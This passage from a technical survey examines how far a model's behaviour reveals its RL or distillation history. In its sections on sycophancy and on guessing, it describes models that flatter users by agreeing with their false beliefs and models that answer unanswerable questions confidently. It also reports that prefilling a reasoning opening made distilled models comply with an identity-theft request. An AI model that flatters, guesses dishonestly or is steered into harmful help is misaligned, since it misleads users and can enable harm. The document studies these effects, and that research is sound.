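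For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

Later measurements fit the idea of drift less well. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gave models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and English and counted the solutions that switched between the two languages, ignoring formulas. With English prompts, switching was rare in nearly every model. The table gives the rates for Chinese prompts.

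| Model | Post-training | Solutions that mix languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and RLHF | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RL, with the language reward | 27.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT on R1's text | 23.6% |
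| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on R1's text | 21.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR triggers language mixing, and the result for QwQ-32B-Preview supports this. But R1-Zero, the only model in the table with RL and no SFT, mixed languages less often than the Qwen base model. It also mixed them less than half as often as R1, although R1 was trained with a reward against mixing. The researchers suggest that always taking the most likely token may explain why their result conflicts with DeepSeek's account. The two students of R1 never had RL, yet their rates were close to their teacher's and about twice R1-Zero's.

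Better evidence for an effect of RL comes from successive checkpoints of one small model, Tina-Open-RS1. Its language mixing increased during RL, and mixed answers scored higher than other answers to the same problem, so GRPO reinforced them. Forcing QwQ-32B-Preview to reason only in Chinese lowered its accuracy on the 500 problems by 5.6 points, which suggests that switching sometimes helps, but the same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues call the link to RLVR preliminary because most of these models also went through other training stages.

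Imitation can even increase language mixing. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, identified the language of each line of reasoning on logic puzzles in six languages and calculated the entropy of the mixture, which is 0 when a model uses a single language. R1 averaged 0.15. Three models trained on R1's text averaged 0.18, 0.26 and 0.23, compared with 0.10, 0.17 and 0.07 for the corresponding models without that training. The researchers suspect that the models trained on R1's text saw mostly English and Chinese examples and switched to those languages when the puzzle was in Arabic, French or Hindi. If so, language mixing that looks like drift caused by a reward can come from a gap in SFT data.

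Wang and colleagues found more language mixing on harder problems. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that on hard tasks, several reasoning models stopped giving even their final answers in the requested language, while non-reasoning models remained comparatively stable. Two of the models that failed were SFT-only students of R1, so the failure is a sign of training on long reasoning, whether or not the model itself was rewarded.

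OpenAI's o3 has produced text that is stranger than mixed languages and harder to count, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A contributor to the forum discussion *The unintelligibility is ours* attributes this to drift, arguing that nothing rewarded o3 for a humanlike style and that repeating a word is inefficient. Schoen reportedly considers an SFT stage the likely cause instead. Neither explanation comes with an experiment that removes one of the training stages.

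### What steering a base model recovers

A study of models' internal workings found a much clearer difference between RL and distillation. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how far a base model could match its reasoning version if it received only occasional nudges. They studied nine pairs of models:

- four Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, trained with RL directly from a base model;
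- four students of DeepSeek-R1, trained only with SFT;
- QwQ-32B, trained with SFT on reasoning and then RL.

The researchers sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring patterns in a model's internal activations. For each kind, they then learned a steering vector, a direction that makes the base model more likely to show that behaviour when added to its activations. They tuned the vectors on the reasoning model's text, pushing the base model towards the reasoning model's next token wherever the two models' predictions differed.

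Finally, they combined the two models in a hybrid. The base model wrote the solution. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, its activations determined which kind of behaviour was due, and the researchers added the corresponding vector to the base model. The reasoning model thus decided when to use a behaviour, and the base model had to carry it out. The share of the gap recovered is

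(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning-model accuracy − base accuracy).

The RL-trained pairs recovered an average of about 76 per cent of the gap across three sets of mathematics problems. The paper reports 11 per cent for the distilled pairs, but its individual results for the four pairs average only about 8 per cent. Including QwQ-32B raises the average to 11 per cent.

Three of the reasoning models come from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and offer the fairest comparison.

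| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | RL | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on R1's text | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29% | 14% | 16% |

On MATH500, the base model scored about 61 per cent and the three reasoning models scored between 96 and 98. The hybrid reached 82 per cent with ORZ-32B and 66 with each of the others. In control runs on two ORZ models, the researchers replaced the vectors with random directions of the same size, and the hybrid did worse than the base model alone. This suggests that the vectors' specific directions mattered.

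Venhoff and colleagues give two possible explanations for the low recovery in distilled models. SFT may have taught those models reasoning behaviours that the base model lacks, so no vector can elicit them. Recovery was almost zero in the two smallest distilled pairs and 15 to 20 per cent in the larger ones, which would make sense if larger base models already have more of the teacher's methods. Alternatively, the base model may contain suitable directions that the procedure for learning vectors failed to find.

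The researchers favour the first explanation, and other work on model internals is consistent with it. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) found directions for reasoning behaviour that were unique to distilled models. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes circuit analyses in which distillation brought many new attention heads into use and GRPO far fewer. Neither finding rules out a failure of the vectors in this experiment. Wording may also contribute, because the vectors had to predict the reasoning model's exact tokens, and a model distilled from R1 writes in a style further from the base model's.

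The method has a serious weakness as a test for RL, because low recovery indicates SFT on another model's reasoning but doesn't show whether RL followed. QwQ-32B had RL and still recovered about as little as R1-Distill-32B. High recovery would be better evidence of RL from a base model, but all four examples come from one model family. The method also requires the weights of both models, so it can't be used with only black-box access.

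### How a student acquires its teacher's marks

The copying problem is a short argument:

1. RL gives a teacher's text some recognisable trait.
2. SFT on that text trains a student to reproduce its traits.
3. A student that never had RL can therefore show the trait.

The conclusion follows, but each premise holds only for some traits. It is doubtful that RL created language mixing, given how rarely R1-Zero mixed languages. SFT can pass on only what the text contains, and it is much less clear that the text contains the teacher's calibration than that it contains its vocabulary.

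DeepSeek's own pipeline relied on such copying. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the SFT data for R1's first stage included reasoning by R1-Zero that people had filtered and corrected. After a round of RL, DeepSeek went back to the original base model and fine-tuned it on new data, so the first round of RL could affect the released R1 only through the text in that data. R1 then had a second round of RL, so it counts as RL-trained, but much of its style may be copied.

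Student models readily copy a teacher's style and vocabulary. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on R1's solutions to 920 past competition problems, using one solution per problem and leaving in the wrong ones. The student used "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" in much the same way as R1. Three models that other teams had trained with RL from the same base almost never used such words and kept the base model's formal, step-by-step style. On AIME 2024, the student's solutions averaged about 14,000 tokens, compared with 1,200 to 10,200 for the RL models.

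An outsider who took hesitant, talkative reasoning as a sign of RL would have misclassified all four models. RL can still produce this trait, since DeepSeek saw a sudden rise in "wait" while training R1-Zero, which has a far larger base model. Hu, Lu and colleagues suggest that RL changes how often a model uses words already common in the base model's output, but has little effect on words the base model rarely produces. SFT can teach those rare words, and it can also spread stranger habits, like the goblins in GPT-5.5's training examples.

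Students may also inherit habits of judgement. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied how two students of R1, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, respond to harmful requests. They supplied the first sentence of the reasoning and let each model continue fifteen times. For a request about identity theft, both students almost always complied when the opening had the model "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, and almost always refused when the opening noted that someone was asking.

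R1 had safety training with a reward model, but DeepSeek documents no such training for the two students. The researchers suggest that both students may have inherited the association from R1. This is plausible because the students have different base models but the same teacher. However, the transfer test covered only students of R1, and models with other teachers might react to the two openings in the same way.

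A student model may copy its teacher's narrow range of answers, but its own range also depends on how many teachers it has. Suppose each teacher always gives its own single answer to a question, and no two teachers agree. A student of one teacher will give only that teacher's answer. A student that learned equally from five, and cannot tell which to imitate, will give each answer a fifth of the time, so two of its answers will differ in 80 per cent of cases. Olmo 3's reasoning model, which had two teachers, lost much of its variety during SFT, but nobody has separated the effect of the number of teachers from the effect of how they were trained.

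Copying a rewarded teacher can also give a student reasoning methods it lacked, even if the teacher's own range is narrower than it once was. Hu, Gu and colleagues cite several studies in which SFT added to the reasoning paths a model uses and RL compressed them. The pass@k curve of R1's 7B student is consistent with this, as it stayed above the base model's curve.

A student can copy its teacher's expressions of confidence without copying its calibration, which also depends on how often the student is right. Suppose a teacher says it is 90 per cent sure and is right 90 per cent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. A weaker student that copies the phrase but is right only 60 per cent of the time is overconfident by 30 points. A student can also be better calibrated than its teacher. If both say they are 90 per cent sure, but the teacher is right 70 per cent of the time and the student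 85 per cent, the teacher is overconfident by 20 points and the student by 5. Only a student that also reproduces the teacher's answers is sure to inherit its calibration.

### Qwen3-8B and the question that survives

Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, combines these difficulties. Its teacher, the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through four stages of post-training, including RL for reasoning and RL for general tasks. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain that the 8B model skipped all the RL stages and learned to reason by distillation, partly from fixed text and partly on-policy.

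No stage of Qwen3-8B's training rewarded it for correct answers or for pleasing people, but it imitates a teacher that was trained with rewards. Its on-policy distillation also has the form of RL, with resemblance to the teacher as the reward, and this may have its own effects on the student's behaviour. A student too small to match its teacher everywhere can raise its reward by concentrating on some of the teacher's answers. Narrow outputs from Qwen3-8B could therefore come from the teacher's RL, the student's limited size, or both.

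It is therefore often impossible to tell whether RL updated this particular model, but it may still be possible to tell whether any model in its ancestry was trained with a reward. A trait can show this only if it is rare in models that learned only from people. Language mixing is not rare enough, since the Qwen2.5 base model mixed languages in 15 per cent of its solutions. A long, hesitant style like R1's is a better candidate.

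A trait can be much stronger evidence that RL was used somewhere in a model's history than that the model itself had RL. In a hypothetical population, 30 per cent of models had RL themselves, 30 per cent had none but copied an RL-trained teacher, and 40 per cent had no RL in their history. A trait appears in 90, 85 and 5 per cent of these groups respectively. Seeing it raises the probability of RL somewhere in the model's history from 60 to 96 per cent, but the probability that the model itself had RL only from 30 to 50 per cent. Further traits that are equally common in the first two groups could bring the first probability close to 100 per cent, but could never raise the second above about 51 per cent.

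## Telling one kind of reward from another

An outsider who is sure that a reward shaped a model's answers may still want to know what the reward was for. The likelihood ratio then compares models rewarded for pleasing people with models rewarded for passing an automatic check. Many recent assistants were trained with both kinds of reward, so the question is often which one produced a particular habit.

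The odds rule implies that two rewards should have different effects only where they score the same answers differently. For example, human raters may like an answer that agrees with a user's mistake, but a check against the facts would mark it wrong. Such a check also gives full marks to a lucky guess and none to an honest "I don't know", even though a rater might appreciate the honest answer.

### Flattery and preference data

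Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with a false belief that a user hints at, instead of correcting it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RL with a KL penalty makes sycophancy more common. At the optimum, agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the reference model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

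Suppose a reference model agrees with a false claim 30 per cent of the time, and answers that agree always score 0.2 higher than answers that don't. At β = 0.1, the optimal model agrees 76 per cent of the time. If the reference model agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the optimal model would agree about 7 per cent of the time. The same reward therefore produces much less flattery when the reference model already rejects the false claim almost every time.

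Only the average rewards matter when the penalty is strong, but a few very high scores can reverse the result when it is weak. Suppose one in twenty agreeing answers scores 1 and the rest score 0, while every correcting answer scores 0.2. At a penalty strength of β = 1, agreeing answers become rarer because their average score is lower. At β = 0.2 they become more common, because the few high scores outweigh the lower average.

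Shapira and colleagues then ask what in the preference data would make a reward model favour agreement. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters and there is plenty of data, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when

E [ log ( P(raters prefer the agreeing answer) / P(raters prefer the correcting answer) ) ] > 0,

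where the average runs over such pairs. It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement in most pairs. If they choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs and 1 per cent of the time in a tenth, they prefer agreement 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average above is slightly negative.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer and generated 64 answers to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to an SFT model's answers. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A PPO-trained version of the model also agreed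 with users' mistakes more often than the SFT version.

A correct automatic check would not favour agreement with a false claim, so flattery is reasonable evidence of preference training. The absence of flattery is weaker evidence against it, because the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. A tester also has to distinguish flattery from a fixed opinion, and can do so by asking the same question twice with opposite hints. A flattering model agrees with the user both times, and the condition on the preference data can hold for both versions of the question.

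Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that flattery is stronger when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because they may believe the misconceptions in their prompts. If experiments confirmed this, the amount of flattery might be a clue to how a developer collected its feedback.

### Guessing and automatic checks

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing the answer to a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of guessing over abstaining by about 7.4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues, point out that most benchmarks use the same scoring, so developers who train for high benchmark scores have a reason to encourage guessing.

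Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect in three Qwen models and one Llama model, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, including mathematics problems from which another model had removed a necessary detail. The refusal rate fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80 per cent. After training, it was 2 per cent or less in nine of the twelve combinations of model and test set, and never above 16 per cent.

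Ordinary training that rewards correct answers leaves out unanswerable problems, because they have no correct answer to check. The models seem to have learned from solvable problems that giving up is never rewarded, and then applied this to problems they should have refused.

In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that reasoning fine-tuning made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science. Reasoning fine-tuning includes more than RL with a correctness check, so this average does not isolate the effect of the reward. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, their guessing reflects a tendency to answer more than a lack of information about whether the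 problem can be solved.

A small change in the training data can reduce the habit. Shi and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for replying "I don't know" to them. The Llama model then refused 75 per cent of unanswerable mathematics problems from outside the training set, compared with none after ordinary training. The smallest Qwen model refused only 1 per cent. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by up to 10 points on one small contest set and by 5 points or less on the other four tests.

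Developers can also give partial credit for abstaining on any question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the size of this credit controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, guessing has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 30 per cent. An outsider who found that a model abstains below about 30 per cent could therefore estimate the credit, but could not rule out other rewards with the same threshold. For example, scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −0.43 for a wrong answer is the same reward, shifted and rescaled.

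*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses automatic checks to train a model to abstain and to ask for the missing information. An earlier SFT stage teaches the same behaviour with examples written by DeepSeek-V3. Guessing is therefore a sign of automatic checks that give no credit for abstaining, not of automatic checks in general. Preference training might also encourage guessing, since some reward models give higher scores to confident wording whether or not the answer is right.

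### Inferring what a model values

A tester can also try to infer the reward from a model's choices. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did something close to this with a model of polite speech from cognitive science. It treats a speaker's choice of an utterance u as a compromise between three aims:

U(u) = ω_inf · U_inf(u) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u).

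U_inf measures how well the utterance conveys the truth, U_soc how good it makes the listener feel, and U_pre how well it projects the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show. The speaker chooses each utterance with probability proportional to exp(αU). This distribution has the same form as the RL optimum, with U as the reward, 1/α as β and a reference model that gives every utterance equal probability.

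In a typical test question, someone asks an expert how their cake tasted. The language model is told the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses among eight replies, such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues estimated the three weights ω from how often the model chose each reply.

To see what determines the weights, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two feedback datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO, for eight runs in total. UltraFeedback contains synthetic judgements meant to favour instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty. HH-RLHF contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

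As expected, UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on informing the listener in both models, and HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on the listener's feelings, most clearly with DPO. Training on the same feedback did not make the two models converge, since Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, and less on self-presentation, with every dataset and method. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The choice between DPO and PPO made little difference to most of the estimates.

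Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback. But the developers of these "base" models had already instruction-tuned them, so some of the difference between Qwen and Llama may come from earlier post-training. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so any difference between datasets in those runs must have come from the prompts or from a preliminary round of SFT on the preferred answers.

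A prompt alone produced the profile that the researchers had expected of sycophancy. When they told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback, the estimates for all three companies' models shifted to low weights on information and real kindness and a high weight on seeming kind. An outsider who couldn't see the instruction might mistake this for the effect of human feedback. The researchers have yet to test whether models deliberately trained to flatter show the same pattern.

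Clearer training signals can override a model's starting preferences. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. They used SFT on three models, DPO on one of these and RLHF on another. Every method moved the model's default answers towards the trained side, even on topics missing from the training data and where the model had initially leaned the other way. All three methods also made it harder to get the opposite view by asking for it. A strong lean can therefore show which side training favoured, but not whether a reward or a set of examples caused it.

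### Random and wrong rewards

The inference from behaviour to reward also assumes that different rewards produce different behaviour. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found a striking exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same mathematics problems under five different rewards:

- the correct answer earns 1;
- the original model's most common answer earns 1, whether or not it is right;
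- a particular wrong answer earns 1;
- any answer in the required box earns 1;
- every answer has a 50 per cent chance of earning 1.

All five rewards improved the model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark. The table gives the results after 150 steps and the share of solutions in which the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning.

| Reward | Accuracy | Solutions with code |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 49% | 65% |
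| Correct answer | 78% | 47% |
| Most common answer | 76% | 72% |
| Wrong answer | 74% | 86% |
| Answer in a box | 71% | 93% |
| Random | 65% | 82% |

After 300 steps, the random reward had raised accuracy by 21 points, compared with 29 for the correct one.

The model could not run its code, so it wrote out the result it expected. Even so, before RL, 61 per cent of its solutions with code were correct, compared with 28 per cent of those without. Making it begin each solution by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy from 49 to 64 per cent without any training. Much of the gain from the uninformative rewards therefore seems to come from a strategy the model already had. On average, 58 per cent of the improvement occurred on problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

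A random reward should have no effect on average in GRPO, because correct answers are as likely to score below the group average as above it. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement they found with random rewards to clipping, a rule that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token at 90 per cent can fall only to 72 per cent, but it can rise to 100 without reaching the upper limit of 108. Clipping therefore limits decreases in the probability of common tokens but not increases, which strengthens whatever the model already does most. Without clipping, whether the model improved depended on chance.

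Other researchers think the model is remembering answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that leaked into Qwen's training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that it says retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), whose authors believe their training data had no such overlap, finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's outputs. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than the correct one changed Shao and colleagues' results by only −0.4 to 4.5 points, which fits the memory explanation. Both explanations may be partly right, and in either case the behaviour was in the model before RL.

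Some of the improvement may not be real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including this one, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. If the test understated the original model's ability, part of the measured gain reflects ability the model already had. Shao and colleagues themselves found that adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt could greatly improve the original model's score.

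The uninformative rewards nearly always failed to help Llama and OLMo 2 models, so different rewards do not always produce similar improvements. Even in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, how often the model writes code distinguishes the rewards better than its accuracy does. Code use rose under every reward, but under the correct one it rose only early in training and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. To use this difference, an outsider would need to know how often the original model wrote code and how each reward would change that.

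### How the starting model and the prompts change the outcome

Clay and colleagues varied the starting model, the reward and the prompts separately. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem. They used SFT to prepare one copy that was more likely to give the right answer and another that almost never gave it. One reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, while the other also gave partial credit for correct steps. The table shows how often each model was right in 128 attempts.

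| Starting model | Before RL | After RL, right or wrong | After RL, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to be right | 27% | 86% | 87% |
| Unmodified | 4% | 10% | 92% |
| Almost never right | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two rewards had very different effects on the unmodified model. On the other two versions, their effects on the success rate were nearly the same, so an outsider could not have told from that rate alone which reward was used. This result comes from one problem and one model, but it shows that the same pair of rewards can be easy or impossible to distinguish depending on which version training starts from.

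With random rewards, the results also depended on the prompts. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics problems raised its mathematics scores, but training it on 10,000 varied chat prompts instead barely improved its score on one mathematics test and lowered its score on another.

In Olmo 3, by contrast, random rewards on 100 mathematics problems made the SFT model's answers slightly less random but cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 86 to about 32 per cent. Scores for general knowledge and instruction-following fell by only two or three points. With random rewards on 10,000 mixed prompts, the model's outputs became much more random after about 400 steps, and scores in all three areas collapsed. Random rewards can therefore either reduce or increase the randomness of a model's outputs.

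Clay and colleagues explain the results by how often the model sees the same prompts. Random rewards on a few problems strengthen the answers the model already tends to give, which helps Qwen and harms Olmo 3. Random rewards on many different prompts reinforce arbitrary behaviour and erode what the model had learned. The comparison changes both the number of prompts and their subject matter, so it does not show which matters more.

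When RL mostly amplifies what a model already did, the model's outputs may reveal more about the base model than about the reward. The evidence for this is strongest for rewards that carry little information. But Shi and colleagues' four models, from two families, all became less willing to refuse when trained with the same correctness check, and Dierking and colleagues used consistent training signals to reverse models' initial leanings.

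### Marks and the rewards they suggest

The table below leaves out low variety because it does little to distinguish one kind of reward from another. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models were trained with rewards for different subjects, yet all of them kept most of the base model's variety.

| Mark | Reward it suggests | Way to get it without that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users' false beliefs | Human preference | A system prompt that puts kindness before honesty |
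| Guessing instead of abstaining | A check with no credit for "I don't know" | SFT on examples that always give an answer (expected from the loss, not measured) |
| Abstaining below a steady level of confidence | A check with credit for "I don't know" | SFT on examples of abstention |
| Stated confidence near the maximum | Human preference | SFT, as with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K |
| Long, heavily formatted answers | Human preference | SFT on popular or model-written answers |
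| Frequent mentions of goblins | A reward for playful style | SFT on answers that mention goblins |
| Leaning to one side on questions of value | Preferences for that side | SFT on that side's answers |
| More correct answers in mathematics | A check of the final answer | Random rewards, or a prompt to use Python, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| More code in mathematics solutions | A reward for using code | Random rewards with Qwen2.5-Math-7B |

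## Whether diversity-preserving reinforcement learning removes the marks

Ordinary RL rewards a model for good answers but not for varied ones. Researchers have changed the training objective in several ways to preserve variety. If these changes work, a model trained with RL may still produce varied outputs, and an outsider who looks only for repetition will not detect the training.

### Ways to change the objective

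One approach pays the model for unfamiliar text. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each token t the reward

r(t) = r_RLHF(t) + η · r_novel(t),

where the first term is the usual RLHF reward with its KL penalty and η sets the weight of the bonus. A small network tries to predict how the next token will change the reference model's internal representation of the text, and the bonus is the size of its error. A token that the model already ranked first earns no bonus. The small network keeps learning during training, so a surprising continuation earns less as it becomes common.

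A second approach compares whole answers. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on human judgements of whether two answers say essentially the same thing. In their method, Darling, an answer's diversity score d is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. The original reward r is then multiplied by d.

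Sinha and colleagues divide each reward r by p̂, the answer's share of the group. This inverse probability scaling cancels the advantage that common answers get from being sampled more often.

Another family of methods uses a different penalty for moving away from the reference model. The objective becomes E[r] − β · D(π, π_ref), where D is a divergence other than the usual reverse KL, such as forward KL. According to Sun and colleagues, earlier experiments with forward KL in DPO and PPO produced more varied but lower-quality outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis also found that training with forward KL still strongly favours the top answer when β is small.

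The last approach leaves the reward unchanged and limits training on problems that the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 16, this factor is 13.8 at p = 0.01 and 0.0005 at p = 0.5. In Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), Chen and colleagues average the factor over the plausible values of p, given how many of eight sampled answers were correct, and use the result to weight the problem. At their setting of k = 16, a problem gets a weight of 6 with no correct answers, 2.1 with one, 0.66 with two and 0.19 with three. Problems with four or more correct answers fall below a cut-off and cause no update. BBG also cuts the weight of correct answers to 0.3, so training works mainly by making mistakes less likely.

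### One prompt with four answers

Suppose the prompt asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, and a model answers 13, 13, 13 and 17. All four answers are correct, so each earns a reward of 1. The table shows the reward after each adjustment and the resulting advantage over the group average.

| Method | Reward for each 13 | Reward for 17 | Advantage of each 13 | Advantage of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
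| Ordinary GRPO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Darling | 0.33 | 1 | −0.17 | +0.50 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 1.33 | 4 | −0.67 | +2.00 |

Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from this group. Darling and inverse scaling both make 17 more likely and 13 less likely, although 13 is correct. BBG would skip the prompt. A different divergence would leave the zeros in place, and only the penalty would act on the model. The curiosity bonus doesn't compare the four answers. It would favour 17 only if the model had not ranked that token first and the small network predicted it poorly.

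If the fourth answer had been 15, which is wrong, its reward under Darling would be 0 × 1 = 0, so being unusual would not help it. Each 13 would then have an advantage of +0.08, and the 15 would have −0.25. Li and colleagues also tried adding the two scores instead of multiplying them. Adding could in principle reward a wrong answer for being unusual, but in practice it worked almost as well.

With a graded reward, Darling can favour a worse answer. If each of the three similar answers scored 0.8 and the different one scored 0.6, ordinary RL would favour the similar answers. Darling multiplies each score by the answer's diversity, which gives 0.27 for each similar answer and 0.6 for the different one, so it favours the different one.

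Inverse scaling favours rare answers more strongly in larger groups. If one correct answer appears ten times among sixteen answers and another appears once, Darling rewards the rare answer 2.5 times as much as the common one, while inverse scaling rewards it ten times as much.

Sinha and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, probabilities proportional to the rewards are a stationary point of their idealised objective. Two equally good answers would each have a probability of 50 per cent, even if the reference model gave them odds of 5:3. Rewards of 1 and 0.5 would give odds of 2:1. But adding 10 to both, which makes no difference in ordinary RL, would change the odds to 22:21. The method therefore suits pass-or-fail checks better than learned reward models, whose zero point is arbitrary.

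### How much variety comes back

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using the same reward model for ordinary GRPO and for Darling. The table shows the number of distinct answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, for NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many acceptable answers. The win rates come from a separate benchmark and are adjusted for answer length.

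| Training | 8B, distinct answers | 8B, win rate | 70B, distinct answers | 70B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.28 | 32% | 2.95 | 45% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 2.08 | 49% | 2.31 | 73% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55% | 4.26 | 80% |

Both Darling models were at least as varied as the models they started from, and they beat the benchmark's fixed set of GPT-4 Turbo answers more often than the GRPO models did. But the starting models were already post-trained, so the table does not show how Darling compares with a true base model. NoveltyBench's classifier was also trained on the same human annotations as the classifier that supplied Darling's reward, so the test measures almost exactly the kind of variety that the training rewarded. The reward classifier agreed with people on 78 per cent of held-out pairs.

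Part of Darling's gain depended on leaving out a step in GRPO, which normally divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Putting the step back lowered the 8B model's score from 5.49 to 3.35. Removing it from ordinary GRPO raised the score only from 2.08 to 2.28, so the removal had a large effect only in combination with the rest of Darling's method.

Darling also helped in mathematics, where training began from true base models. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, Qwen3-14B had a pass@1 of 19 per cent before RL, 32 after GRPO and 36 after Darling. Its pass@128 rose from 55 per cent to 60 with GRPO and 70 with Darling. On OlympiadBench, one of the four, the GRPO model fell below the base model at k = 128, but the Darling model stayed ahead at every k tested on all four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

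BBG had a similar effect on pass@k without a bonus for variety. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it was the only method whose pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks. On MATH-500, pass@256 was 96.2 per cent for the base model, 93.0 after GRPO and 96.6 after BBG. But BBG's success rate on the first attempt was 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points below that of the best alternative on each benchmark.

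Stopping training early also recovered much of the loss. With another method that emphasises negative examples, stopping after 5 passes through the data instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7 to 77.4 per cent, close to the base model's 78.5, but lowered pass@1 from 38.5 to 36.3. Whether the pass@k curves cross can therefore depend on how long a developer trains as well as on whether they use RL.

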